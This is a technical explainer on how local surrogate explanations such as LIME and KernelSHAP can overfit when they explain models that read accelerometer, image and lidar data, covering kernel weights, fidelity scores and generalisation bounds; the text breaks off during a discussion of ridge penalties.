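# Overfitting in local surrogate explanations of models that read sensor data

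## What is a local surrogate explanation, and how is one made from sensor data?

A local surrogate explanation accounts for one prediction by a trained machine-learning model. The explaining software runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a much simpler formula (usually linear) to the outputs, and presents the formula's coefficients as the reasons for the prediction. The formula is called the surrogate, and it is local because it only has to match the model near that one input.

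The approach is popular partly because it requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals. Its best-known form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced for text and images in *Why Should I Trust You?* A close relative is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original LIME paper.

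Engineers also use these methods on models that read data from accelerometers, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A surrogate is a regression fitted to a limited sample, so it can overfit. Overfitting in the surrogate does not change the model's behavior, but the explanation may attribute the model's output to the wrong sensor, moment or part of an image.

### A window of accelerometer readings

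Take as an example *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Thirty volunteers walked, climbed stairs, went down stairs, sat, stood and lay down with a phone at the waist. The phone recorded rotation as well as acceleration along three axes, 50 times a second. The dataset divides the recordings into overlapping stretches of 2.56 seconds, or 128 time steps. A fixed stretch like this, given to a model as one input, is called a sensor window. This example uses only acceleration, so each window contains three axes times 128 time steps, or 384 numbers.

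Suppose a classifier takes those 384 numbers and returns a probability for each of the six activities. For one window, it returns 0.90 for walking upstairs. To show which axis and which part of the 2.56 seconds produced that 0.90, an explanation gives each feature an attribution, a number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. The review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes how researchers have applied both LIME and a kernel-based version of SHAP to models trained on this dataset.

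### LIME, step by step

LIME first groups neighbouring readings into segments and switches each segment on or off as a unit. Separate attributions for all 384 readings would be hard to read, and replacing a single reading will often barely change the model's output. Cutting each of the three axes into eight runs of 16 readings gives 24 segments, each about a third of a second long.

Next, the explainer makes altered copies of the window, called perturbed inputs. For each copy, it draws a mask, which is a list of 24 ones and zeros. A one leaves a segment as the phone recorded it, and a zero switches the segment off by overwriting its readings with a fill value, such as zero, the mean of the segment or random noise. Most models need a fill value because they cannot accept a window with missing readings. A mask of all ones gives back the original window.

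The rule for drawing masks and the fill value together determine the distribution of the perturbed inputs, called the fitting distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues first drew at random how many components to keep and then which ones. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the image version of the software instead flips a fair coin for each segment. With 24 segments, coin flips keep about 12, and fewer than one mask in a thousand keeps 20 or more. Most of the "nearby" inputs would then be windows with roughly half of their content overwritten.

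The explainer then runs the model on each perturbed input and records the output, here the probability of walking upstairs. Each run is called a query. The LIME package's documentation lists defaults of 1,000 queries for an image and 5,000 for a row of tabular data.

Perturbed inputs that resemble the original should matter more, so each one receives a weight that shrinks with distance:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

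Here $x$ is the original window, $z$ is the perturbed input, $D$ is a measure of distance between them and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small kernel width makes the weight fall quickly with distance, and a large one gives near and distant inputs almost the same weight. The effect of a given width depends on the distance measure. For images, the package uses a width of 0.25 and a distance based on the angle between masks. For tabular data, it uses straight-line distance and a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which would be about 14.7 for 384 columns. Garreau and Mardaoui write the image kernel with $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so the same setting gives a somewhat wider kernel than it would in the original formula.

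What remains is a regression. LIME chooses the surrogate that solves

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $f$ is the model, and $f(z)$ is its output for the perturbed input $z$.
- $z'$ is the mask that produced $z$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the whole collection of perturbed inputs with their masks.
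- $g$ is a candidate surrogate, and $G$ is the family of allowed candidates. For a linear surrogate, $g(z')=\beta_0+\beta_1z'_1+\dots+\beta_{24}z'_{24}$.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity.
- $\xi(x)$ is the winning surrogate, the explanation of the prediction for $x$.

The sum is a weighted squared error, which is small when the surrogate's outputs are close to the model's, especially for perturbed inputs near the original. The penalty limits the number or size of the surrogate's nonzero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most $K$ nonzero coefficients. They approximated the solution by picking $K$ features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting those $K$ by least squares. The package's default is ridge regression, which instead adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, shrinking all of them a little.

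The last step is to read the coefficients. If the segment covering time steps 49 to 64 on the vertical axis has a coefficient of 0.20, the surrogate's output is 0.20 higher with the recorded readings in that segment than with the fill value. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, under coin-flip masks, many queries and a very wide kernel, such a coefficient converges to the model's average output with the segment on minus its average output with the segment off, while the other segments vary at random in both cases. An attribution therefore depends on the fill value and on the half-overwritten windows used to compute it.

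### KernelSHAP as the same regression with other weights

KernelSHAP starts from a different idea, the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to the accelerometer window, the rule runs like this. Start with all 24 segments switched off, switch them on one at a time in some order, and note how much the model's output changes when segment $i$ comes on. Average that change over every possible order. Written over subsets instead of orders, the attribution is

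$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\Bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ segments, $S$ is a subset without segment $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's output with only the segments in $S$ present. With 24 segments there are about 16.8 million subsets to run, which is too many for most purposes.

Lundberg and Lee showed that the same numbers come out of a weighted linear regression on the masks. The surrogate is again linear, $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz'_i$, and the loss is again a weighted squared error. The penalty disappears, and the weight becomes

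$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of segments present and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of masks with that many present. Because the problem is now a regression, the software can estimate all the attributions together from a sample of masks. The choice of weights is what makes the coefficients Shapley values. Other weightings lead to other recognisable coefficients, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out.

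When either no segments or all segments are present, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, these infinite weights act as two hard constraints. The constant $\phi_0$ must equal the model's output for the fully overwritten window, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions must equal the output for the recorded window. If the classifier returns 0.15 for the overwritten window and 0.90 for the recorded one, the 24 attributions must add up to 0.75. LIME does not impose these constraints, so its surrogate's output can differ from the prediction it is meant to explain.

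The two sets of weights look quite unlike each other. For 24 segments, with LIME's image settings:

| Segments present | LIME weight per mask | KernelSHAP weight per mask |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.996 | 0.042 |
| 18 | 0.87 | 0.0000016 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.00000006 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.0000016 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.042 |

LIME's weight falls steadily as more of the window disappears. KernelSHAP's is symmetrical, so a mask with one segment present counts as much as a mask with one segment missing. The tiny weights of individual masks in the middle exaggerate the contrast a bit, since there are 2.7 million masks with exactly 12 segments present. Together they weigh 0.16, against 1 for the 24 masks with a single segment missing. Even so, "local" means something different in KernelSHAP, where an almost entirely overwritten window is among the most influential inputs.

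Both methods leave open what it means for a segment to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish several answers that researchers tend to conflate. One is to replace the segment with a fixed reference, such as zeros. Another is to average the model's outputs over many replacement values, such as values from other recordings. A third, more demanding answer is to average the outputs over values that the missing readings would plausibly take given the readings still present. The second and third agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which successive accelerometer readings from a person climbing stairs are not.

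### Other signals, images and point clouds

Moving from one sensor to another changes how the explainer forms segments and how it switches them off. The regression stays the same.

For signals with several channels, equal-length segments are the simplest choice. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021), which adapts LIME to forecasting models, starts from equal windows and adds segmentations that follow recurring patterns or changes in the signal. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) explains a model that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last. It uses equal windows alongside a method that places the cuts so that readings within a segment stay as close as possible to the segment's mean. It lists five options for filling altered segments: zero, one, the segment's mean, uniform noise and normal noise.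 Its masks mark an altered segment with a one, the reverse of LIME's convention, so anyone comparing coefficients across software should check the signs first.

Some uses, such as colouring a plot, need an attribution for every time step. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each segment's attribution by the segment's length. An attribution of 0.20 over 16 readings becomes 0.0125 for each reading, and the sum is still 0.20. Copying the segment's full attribution to each reading would inflate the total, especially for long segments.

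In a camera image, the segments are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. LIME's default algorithm groups pixels into superpixels by colour and position. By default, LIME fills a hidden patch with its mean colour, but the user can choose a fixed colour such as black.

Lidar produces a point cloud, an unordered list of positions in three-dimensional space. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, divide the cloud into segments by picking starting points spread widely over the object and clustering the remaining points around them. Fill values suit this data badly because the numbers are coordinates, and setting a segment's coordinates to zero would move its points to one location instead of removing them. Tan and Kotthaus delete the segment's points, which works because the networks they study accept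 a cloud of any size.

### Goodness of fit and ordinary overfitting

Since all of these explanations come from regressions, the usual way to judge a regression applies to them too. The most common score is R-squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an observed value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the regression's prediction of it and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the observed values. R-squared is 1 when the predictions are exact and 0 when they do no better than always guessing the mean. For a surrogate, the observed values are the model's outputs, so R-squared measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP weight their observations, so the natural version of R-squared for them also weights the squared errors.

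Overfitting happens when a regression captures accidents of its sample along with any real pattern. If 30 observations of pure noise are regressed on 24 columns of coin flips, least squares will find coefficients that make the columns seem useful, even though they are unrelated to the noise. On average, R-squared will be 24/29, or about 0.83. With 25 observations the fit would normally be perfect, because the regression has 25 coefficients to adjust, counting the constant. With 1,000 observations the average R-squared drops to about 0.02.

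Overfitting shows up as a gap between a regression's error on the observations used to fit it (the training error) and its error on observations kept aside (the held-out error). In the coin-flip case, the training error is small, but the held-out error is worse than that of guessing the mean, so the held-out R-squared is below zero. A regression can also underfit, as when a straight line is fitted to a strongly curved pattern and does poorly on both old and new data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the risk of underfitting for LIME, noting that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate describes it faithfully.

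Adjusted R-squared is a partial remedy that needs no new data. It lowers the score according to the number of coefficients, which brings the average in the 30-observation example to exactly zero. Tan and Kotthaus report a weighted form of it for their point-cloud surrogates because plain R-squared is too high in small samples. The adjustment is meaningful only when there are more observations than coefficients, and it doesn't measure how well the surrogate fits inputs unlike those in the sample.

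LIME's software returns an R-squared value with every explanation. This value is a training score, because the software computes it on the same perturbed inputs, with the same weights, that it used to fit the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested a similar check in 2016, which was to estimate the explanation's faithfulness on the perturbed inputs $\mathcal{Z}$ and show the estimate to the user.

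## What does it mean for an explanation to overfit?

A surrogate with a high R-squared on its own perturbed inputs can still give a bad explanation, for several unrelated reasons that have no agreed names. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a steadier variant of LIME, uses "overfitting" for a possible side effect of earlier attempts to stabilise LIME. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues ask whether explanations generalise, meaning whether surrogates fit as well around new inputs as around the model's training inputs. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an explanation generalises if it stays much the same after the model is retrained without the explained input.

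Part of the trouble is that nobody can diagnose overfitting without saying which inputs the explanation should cover. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six ways of building a local surrogate, LIME and KernelSHAP among them, and found no consensus on what "local" means. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, deals with this by naming a second distribution alongside the fitting distribution. This evaluation distribution, $\mu$, describes the inputs on which the surrogate ought to match the model, and the error is

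$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr]$$

The same surrogate gets a different score for each choice of $\mu$. In one of Burger's experiments, the average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the explained input, where only 4.3% of the test points fell.

An explanation overfits when it closely fits the sample used to train the surrogate, or a single input, but fails on the inputs it ought to cover. This can happen in three ways.

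### Three ways to overfit

The surrogate may fit only its finite sample of perturbed inputs. Suppose an explainer uses 30 queries on the stair climber's window, which has 24 segments. The classifier relies on the vertical axis, but in a way that no weighted sum of segments reproduces exactly, so the regression uses some of its 25 coefficients to fit the residual. A stretch of sideways readings gets an attribution of 0.12 only because it was switched on in the copies where the residual was positive. With 30 new masks, the 0.12 would probably vanish or move to another segment. Measuring the surrogate's fidelity on new perturbed inputs from the same fitting distribution reveals this overfitting.

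Testing a surrogate on more inputs from the distribution used to fit it does not show whether it also fits real readings. Suppose an explainer queries a classifier 5,000 times, replacing segments of a phone's readings with zeros. A phone at a walker's waist always registers gravity, so the classifier's training data contained no vertical readings that stayed at zero for a third of a second. The classifier's output drops sharply whenever one vertical segment is set to zero, and the surrogate correctly gives that segment a coefficient of 0.20. But if the engineer replaces the segment with readings from the same person walking on level ground, the output barely changes. The coefficient described the classifier's reaction to a flat line, but the engineer took it as evidence about stairs. One way to look for this problem is to test the surrogate on inputs from a different source. *Accurate and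 Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) scores surrogates on perturbed inputs from a different generator from the one used to fit them.

An explanation may also hold for one reading and fail for its neighbours. Moving the window forward by two time steps, or 0.04 seconds, keeps 126 of its 128 time steps, and the classifier again returns about 0.90. Yet a good surrogate at the first window attributes the score to the vertical axis, and an equally good one at the second attributes it to the forward axis. Both surrogates may be accurate, since the classifier itself may change that abruptly. The mistake is to read the first explanation as an account of how the classifier recognises stair climbing in general. *Incremental XAI* (2024) observes that local explanations are faithful only for similar inputs, but are so common that people misuse them to understand a model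 in general. Even similarity may not be enough, since *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites earlier findings that inputs with no meaningful difference between them can get very different linear explanations.

A good held-out score does not guarantee stable coefficients. Burger applied LIME's fitting procedure to 250 records from a census dataset, drawing the perturbed inputs from real records nearby. When Burger drew a second sample from the same nearby records, the held-out squared error stayed at 0.00642, but the top feature changed for 8% of the explained records. When Burger shuffled feature values between the sampled records, which breaks up their natural combinations, the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the error stayed between 0.00641 and 0.00658.

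### Two faults that look similar

Underfitting, unlike overfitting, is visible in the sample used to fit the surrogate. Suppose the window contains two strides, each filling one segment, and the classifier returns 0.90 if at least one stride is present and 0.15 if both are missing. With coin-flip masks and equal weights, the best linear surrogate has a constant of about 0.34 and a coefficient of 0.375 for each stride. Its output is 0.34 with no strides, 0.71 with one and 1.09 with both, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The error is about 0.19 in every case, and R-squared will still be two thirds after a million queries.

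Those coefficients would, however, be nearly the same from one large sample to the next. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026), a study of energy systems, repeats each LIME explanation ten times and treats near-identical coefficients as a sign that the linear approximation works well. There is reason to doubt this inference, because near-identical coefficients show only that the sample was large enough for repeated fits to give almost the same line.

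The usual way to fix underfitting is to use a smaller neighbourhood, because most smooth curves look straight from close up. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that too large a neighbourhood can make the surrogate a poor match for the model. But LIME can also fail with too small a neighbourhood. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that a small enough kernel width can drive all the surrogate's coefficients to zero.

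An explanation can also look wrong because the model is at fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation attributed a prediction to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation looked absurd, but it correctly described the classifier, which had learned a coincidence in its training data.

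The same could happen with the phones. If most of the stair-climbing volunteers had worn theirs at a slight tilt, the classifier might have learned the tilt, and a faithful explanation would attribute the prediction to the sideways axis. An engineer could easily dismiss that as an overfitted surrogate. If the attribution persists with fresh queries and realistic substitute readings, the training data is the more likely cause. Fidelity scores can't distinguish the two because, as Burger notes, a surrogate can faithfully reproduce the model's errors.

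### The theory of Li, Nagarajan, Plumb and Talwalkar

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, asked when an explanation fitted to a finite set of real inputs will also describe the model on new ones. They start from a standard measure called neighbourhood fidelity:

$$\mathrm{NF}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\bigr]$$

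Here $D$ is the distribution of real inputs, $N_x$ is a distribution of points near $x$, and $g_x$ is the surrogate fitted at $x$. Despite its name, the quantity is an error, so lower is better. Estimating it means fitting a surrogate at a recorded window, then comparing the surrogate with the model on altered versions of that window. These altered versions may be unlike anything a sensor would record.

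The mirrored version swaps the two roles:

$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N^{\mathrm{mir}}_x}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]$$

The surrogate is now fitted around a nearby point $x'$ and compared with the model at the recorded window $x$, so every error in the average is measured on a real input. However, some of the surrogates explain the model around unrealistic points.

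Their theorem on explanations bounds the mirrored error on new data. Let $S$ be a set of $m$ real inputs used to fit the surrogates. Then, with high probability over the draw of $S$ and leaving out a small term for that probability,

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MNF}(f,g)}_{\text{test error}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N^{\mathrm{mir}}_{x_i}}\bigl[(f(x_i)-g_{x'}(x_i))^2\bigr]}_{\text{training error}}\;+\;\underbrace{O\bigl(\rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal G_{\text{local}})\ln m\bigr)}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

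The complexity term limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. One of its factors, $\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal G_{\text{local}})$, is the Rademacher complexity of the family of surrogates. It measures how well the family's best member can match random plus and minus signs attached to the $m$ inputs, because a family that can match random signs can also overfit. For linear surrogates with bounded coefficients, this factor shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$.

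The other factor is new. Li and colleagues call it the disjointedness factor:

$$\rho_S=\int\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_{N^{\mathrm{mir}}_{x_i}}(x')^2}\;dx'$$

where $p_{N^{\mathrm{mir}}_{x_i}}$ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the $i$-th input. If all the neighbourhoods coincide, $\rho_S$ is 1. If none of them overlap, it is $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt m$ from the Rademacher complexity, and collecting more data no longer tightens the bound.

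For the cases in between, Li and colleagues give a simplified example with uniform neighbourhoods that each cover the same fraction $q$ of the data. The factor is then $1/\sqrt q$, and multiplying it by $1/\sqrt m$ gives $1/\sqrt{qm}$, where $qm$ is the number of real inputs in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 recorded windows and neighbourhoods that cover 1% of them, each surrogate has about 100 windows to fit, and the complexity term is proportional to 1/10, ignoring the logarithm. If each neighbourhood contains a single window, the term is ten times as large.

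Surrogates fitted to very small neighbourhoods generalise badly when the data is limited. A line can pass through one or two points whatever the model does elsewhere, so a tiny training error doesn't show that the line matches the model. In a wide neighbourhood, one line must follow the model over a larger region, so the training error rises. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) adds that even an accurate surrogate for a tiny region would probably not be much use. In the paper's toy example, one coefficient changed sign as the region grew, so the choice of width can reverse an explanation.

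### The experiment on UCI regression data

Li and colleagues tested the theory on several regression datasets from the UCI repository, which contain tables of numbers, not raw sensor windows. They trained some neural networks in the ordinary way and others with a penalty from Plumb and colleagues that makes a network easier to approximate with local lines. They fitted linear explanations on half of the data held back from training and tested them on the other half. The neighbourhood widths ranged from the smallest distance between any two examples to half the largest.

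The test error exceeded the training error, and on most datasets the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. The training error rose steadily with width, but the test error fell over part of the range, so some widening worsened the fit to the training data while improving the fit to new data. At well-chosen widths, the disjointedness factor grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, without a sharp rise in either error. For 10,000 inputs, $m^{0.2}$ is about 6, while the worst case, $\sqrt m$, is 100.

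These results support the predicted direction of the effect, but they are a weak guide to any particular explanation. The bound applies to the average over many explanations, so an individual one can still be bad. It also assumes that the inputs used to fit the surrogates were not used to train the model. Existing explainers don't directly minimise the mirrored error, so the theorem applies to them only indirectly. Li and colleagues concede that in high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. A window of 384 readings could well have the same problem.

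Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, later found a similar obstacle for an outside auditor who sees only real inputs, the model's decisions and the explanations. To check the explanations, the auditor needs an amount of data roughly inversely proportional to the share of real inputs inside the smallest local region. They also construct a simple dataset of three concentric spheres, on which a linear explanation at the outer sphere must either differ from the model's decisions on at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 24 features, that limit is about one input in 94 billion. Unlike their auditor, however, an engineer using LIME can run the model on new inputs.

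### What unlimited queries would solve

Li and colleagues write that the question they study, how well an explanation generalises, is "neither conceptually nor practically interesting" when the explainer draws its perturbed inputs from a Gaussian distribution of its own and the surrogate only has to match the model on that distribution. The explainer can then draw unlimited new inputs and label them with the model, so a large enough sample eliminates the gap between training and held-out error. Their theorem is meant for explainers such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, which fit every surrogate to a reweighted version of one fixed set of real inputs.

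The argument is right, and it applies to LIME. Someone who suspects that a LIME explanation has overfitted its sample can run more queries, whereas a medical statistician with 30 patients cannot get 5,000 more. With 5,000 coin-flip queries for 25 coefficients, sampling would add only about half a percent to the squared error in the two-stride example. KernelSHAP has a finite number of masks, so with few enough segments the software can run them all and leave no sampling error. In practice queries take time, and an explainer may stop too early, but more computing time would fix that.

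Unlimited queries remove the surrogate's overfitting to its sample but do not reduce its underfitting. Its error falls only to that of the best available line, which is still off by 0.19 in the two-stride example, so Li and colleagues overstate one thing when they say that the error itself becomes arbitrarily small.

They also do nothing about a fitting distribution that differs from real readings, as an example in the same paper shows. Take a model with two features,

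$$f(x)=x_1-\beta x_1x_2^2$$

and suppose that $x_2$ is always zero in real data. It might be the difference between two accelerometers bolted together. On real data the model's output is simply $x_1$, so the right coefficient is 1. Now let the explainer draw perturbed inputs around the origin, varying both features with a variance of 1. The average of $x_2^2$ is then 1 instead of 0, and the best line gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5, the coefficient is −4, and infinitely many queries only make it a more exact −4.

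Fitting the surrogate to real inputs gives the correct coefficient of 1, but the sample is again limited and the explanation can be ambiguous. If a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$ in real data, then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1+2x_3$ fit equally well, though the model uses only $x_1$. Altering the inputs so that the two features differ would show that $x_3$ has no effect. Two sensor channels that always move together would create the same ambiguity, so an engineer has to decide whether the explanation should describe the model's output on realistic data or its dependence on each channel.

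More queries at one reading also don't show that its explanation holds for the next. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP explanations fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and explanations based on the slope at a point fail it for differentiable functions in general. The proofs assume exact SHAP values and slopes, so sampling error does not cause these failures. The same kinds of explanation become informative if the user already knows that the tree is shallow, or that the function's slopes and curvature are small. For the stair climber's classifier, that knowledge would have to come from outside the explanation.

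## When does the surrogate fit its own sample instead of the model?

In most regressions, the noise comes from the measurements. For example, two patients with identical records can recover at different speeds, and a regression can fit that difference as if it were a pattern. A trained classifier normally has no such noise, because it returns the same output for the same window. When a surrogate is fitted to the classifier, the part of the classifier's behaviour that no weighted sum of segments can express acts as noise.

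### Noise from a model that has none

In the two-stride example, the best linear surrogate is off by about 0.19 for every mask. The other 22 segments are unrelated to this error, but in a finite sample some of them will correlate with it by chance and receive spurious coefficients.

With coin-flip masks and equal weights, an accidental coefficient is typically about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ in size, where $\sigma$ is the typical misfit and $n$ is the number of queries. For a misfit of 0.19 and 1,000 queries, that is 0.012. The largest of the 22 accidental coefficients would usually be a bit more than twice that, which is harmless beside the 0.375 that each stride receives. With 100 queries, the largest would be around 0.09, and an engineer might suspect that the classifier uses the sideways axis to recognize stairs. If the classifier's output were a weighted sum of the segments, $\sigma$ would be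 zero, and 25 suitable queries would recover all 25 coefficients exactly.

A surrogate is more likely to fit its own sample when the model needs many segments at once. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out LIME's coefficients for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright. When the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficients that irrelevant superpixels get by chance also shrink as $p$ grows, but more slowly, and the ratio of real to chance coefficients is about $\sqrt{n/2^p}$ for $n$ queries. With ten superpixels and 1,000 queries, both are about 0.002. This happens because a coin-flip mask keeps all ten superpixels only once in 1,024 draws on average, so in more than a third of samples no random mask triggers the detector. A classifier that recognised stair climbing only from a complete stride across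 ten segments would have the same problem.

### How much fit comes from chance alone

When the model's output is entirely unrelated to the features, as in the coin-flip regression, an unweighted least-squares fit with $d$ features and $n$ queries has an average R-squared of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{d}{n-1}$$

Subtracting the mean from the $n$ outputs leaves a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The $d$ feature columns span a $d$-dimensional subspace, and least squares projects the vector onto it. R-squared is the projection's squared length divided by the vector's squared length. If the outputs are unrelated to the features, the vector has no preferred direction, so each dimension accounts for an equal share of its squared length on average, and the expected R-squared is $d/(n-1)$.

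| Queries | 24 segments | 48 segments | 384 single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An explainer that treats each of the 384 readings in a window as a feature will perfectly fit any model's outputs on 385 queries or fewer. At 1,000 queries, an R-squared of 0.38 may come from overfitting alone. In that case, the surrogate's squared error on new perturbed inputs would be about 60% larger than that of always guessing the mean, a held-out R-squared of about −0.6. Cutting the same window into 48 segments and using those as features removes most of the problem without requiring more queries.

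### What distance weighting costs

The table assumes that every query counts equally. LIME's kernel gives distant copies less weight, so the surrogate effectively relies on fewer queries than the software ran. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ if all the weights $w_i$ are equal, and about 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest combined. When $n_{\text{eff}}$ is well above $d$, the R-squared due to chance is roughly $d/n_{\text{eff}}$.

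Take LIME's original formula, with straight-line distance between masks. A mask with $k$ segments off lies at a squared distance of $k$ from the original, so its weight is $\exp(-k/s^2)$, where $s$ is the kernel width. Writing $a=\exp(-1/s^2)$ turns the weight into $a^k$: each segment multiplies it by $a$ if off and by 1 if on. Since each segment is off with probability one half, the average multiplier is $(1+a)/2$ and the average squared multiplier is $(1+a^2)/2$. The segments are independent, so these averages multiply, and for a large sample

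$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\left[\frac{(1+a)^2}{2(1+a^2)}\right]^d$$

At a kernel width of 1, each additional segment multiplies the effective number of queries by 0.824, a reduction of about 18%. With 16 segments, 1,000 queries count as only about 45, and the R-squared due to chance is roughly a third, compared with 0.016 if every query counted fully.

With 48 segments, 5,000 queries have an effective sample size below one. That figure has no literal meaning for an actual sample, but it is a sign that the weighting depends on masks too rare to turn up in 5,000 draws. In practice, the LIME package treats the first row of the sample as the original input, which has a weight of 1. At these settings, that row has more than ten thousand times the combined weight of the other 4,999, and a single row can't determine 48 coefficients.

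Ordinary formulas for a coefficient's uncertainty may not account for this loss. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) derives a distribution for LIME's coefficients from generalised least squares, where a low weight means an imprecise measurement. LIME gives a distant copy a low weight because it is less relevant, although the model's output for it is as exact as for any other copy. The resulting variance decreases as $n$ grows, when it should decrease only as $n_{\text{eff}}$ grows. In the 16-segment example, that would make confidence intervals almost five times too narrow.

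### The released code and the formula use different distances

None of this applies to LIME's image software at its default settings, because it uses the cosine distance between masks instead of straight-line distance. A copy with $k$ of $d$ segments off is at distance $1-\sqrt{1-k/d}$ from the original. This depends only on the fraction of segments that are off, so adding segments does not push the typical copy further away. With 24 segments and the default width of 0.25, 1,000 queries have an effective sample size of about 900.

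*GLIME* attributes LIME's instability to tiny weights, and its analysis combines the original formula with the package's width of 0.25. For 20 segments, this gives a weight of about $10^{-7}$ to a copy with one segment off and about $10^{-70}$ to a copy with half of them off. Anyone who programs LIME from the formula with that width will get these tiny weights, but the released code gives the copy with half its segments off a weight of about 0.5.

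Some software measures distance on the readings themselves, as DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* does for time series. Switching off a segment with large readings then moves a copy further from the original, so switching off the axis that registers gravity lowers the copy's weight more than switching off a sideways axis with small readings. Straight-line distance would also depend on the units. Recording acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity would make every distance 9.8 times as large, which has the same effect as making the kernel 9.8 times narrower.

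DIANNA's code also sets the share of the series to keep at 0.1 instead of 0.5. A feature that is on in only a tenth of the copies varies less than one that is on in half of them, so the regression estimates its coefficient less precisely. For the same misfit, 1,000 queries at 0.1 give about the same precision as 360 queries at 0.5.

### Penalties and "top k" lists

A penalty is the standard protection against overfitting, but the ones in these packages do less than their names suggest. LIME's default ridge penalty comes from the scikit-learn library, and scikit-learn's *Ridge* multiplies the sum of squared coefficients by a constant $\lambda$, which is 1 by default. When the features are nearly uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by about

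$$\frac{Tv}{Tv+\lambda}$$

where $T$ is the total weight of the queries and $v$ is the variance of a feature, which is 0.25 for an evenly weighted coin flip.

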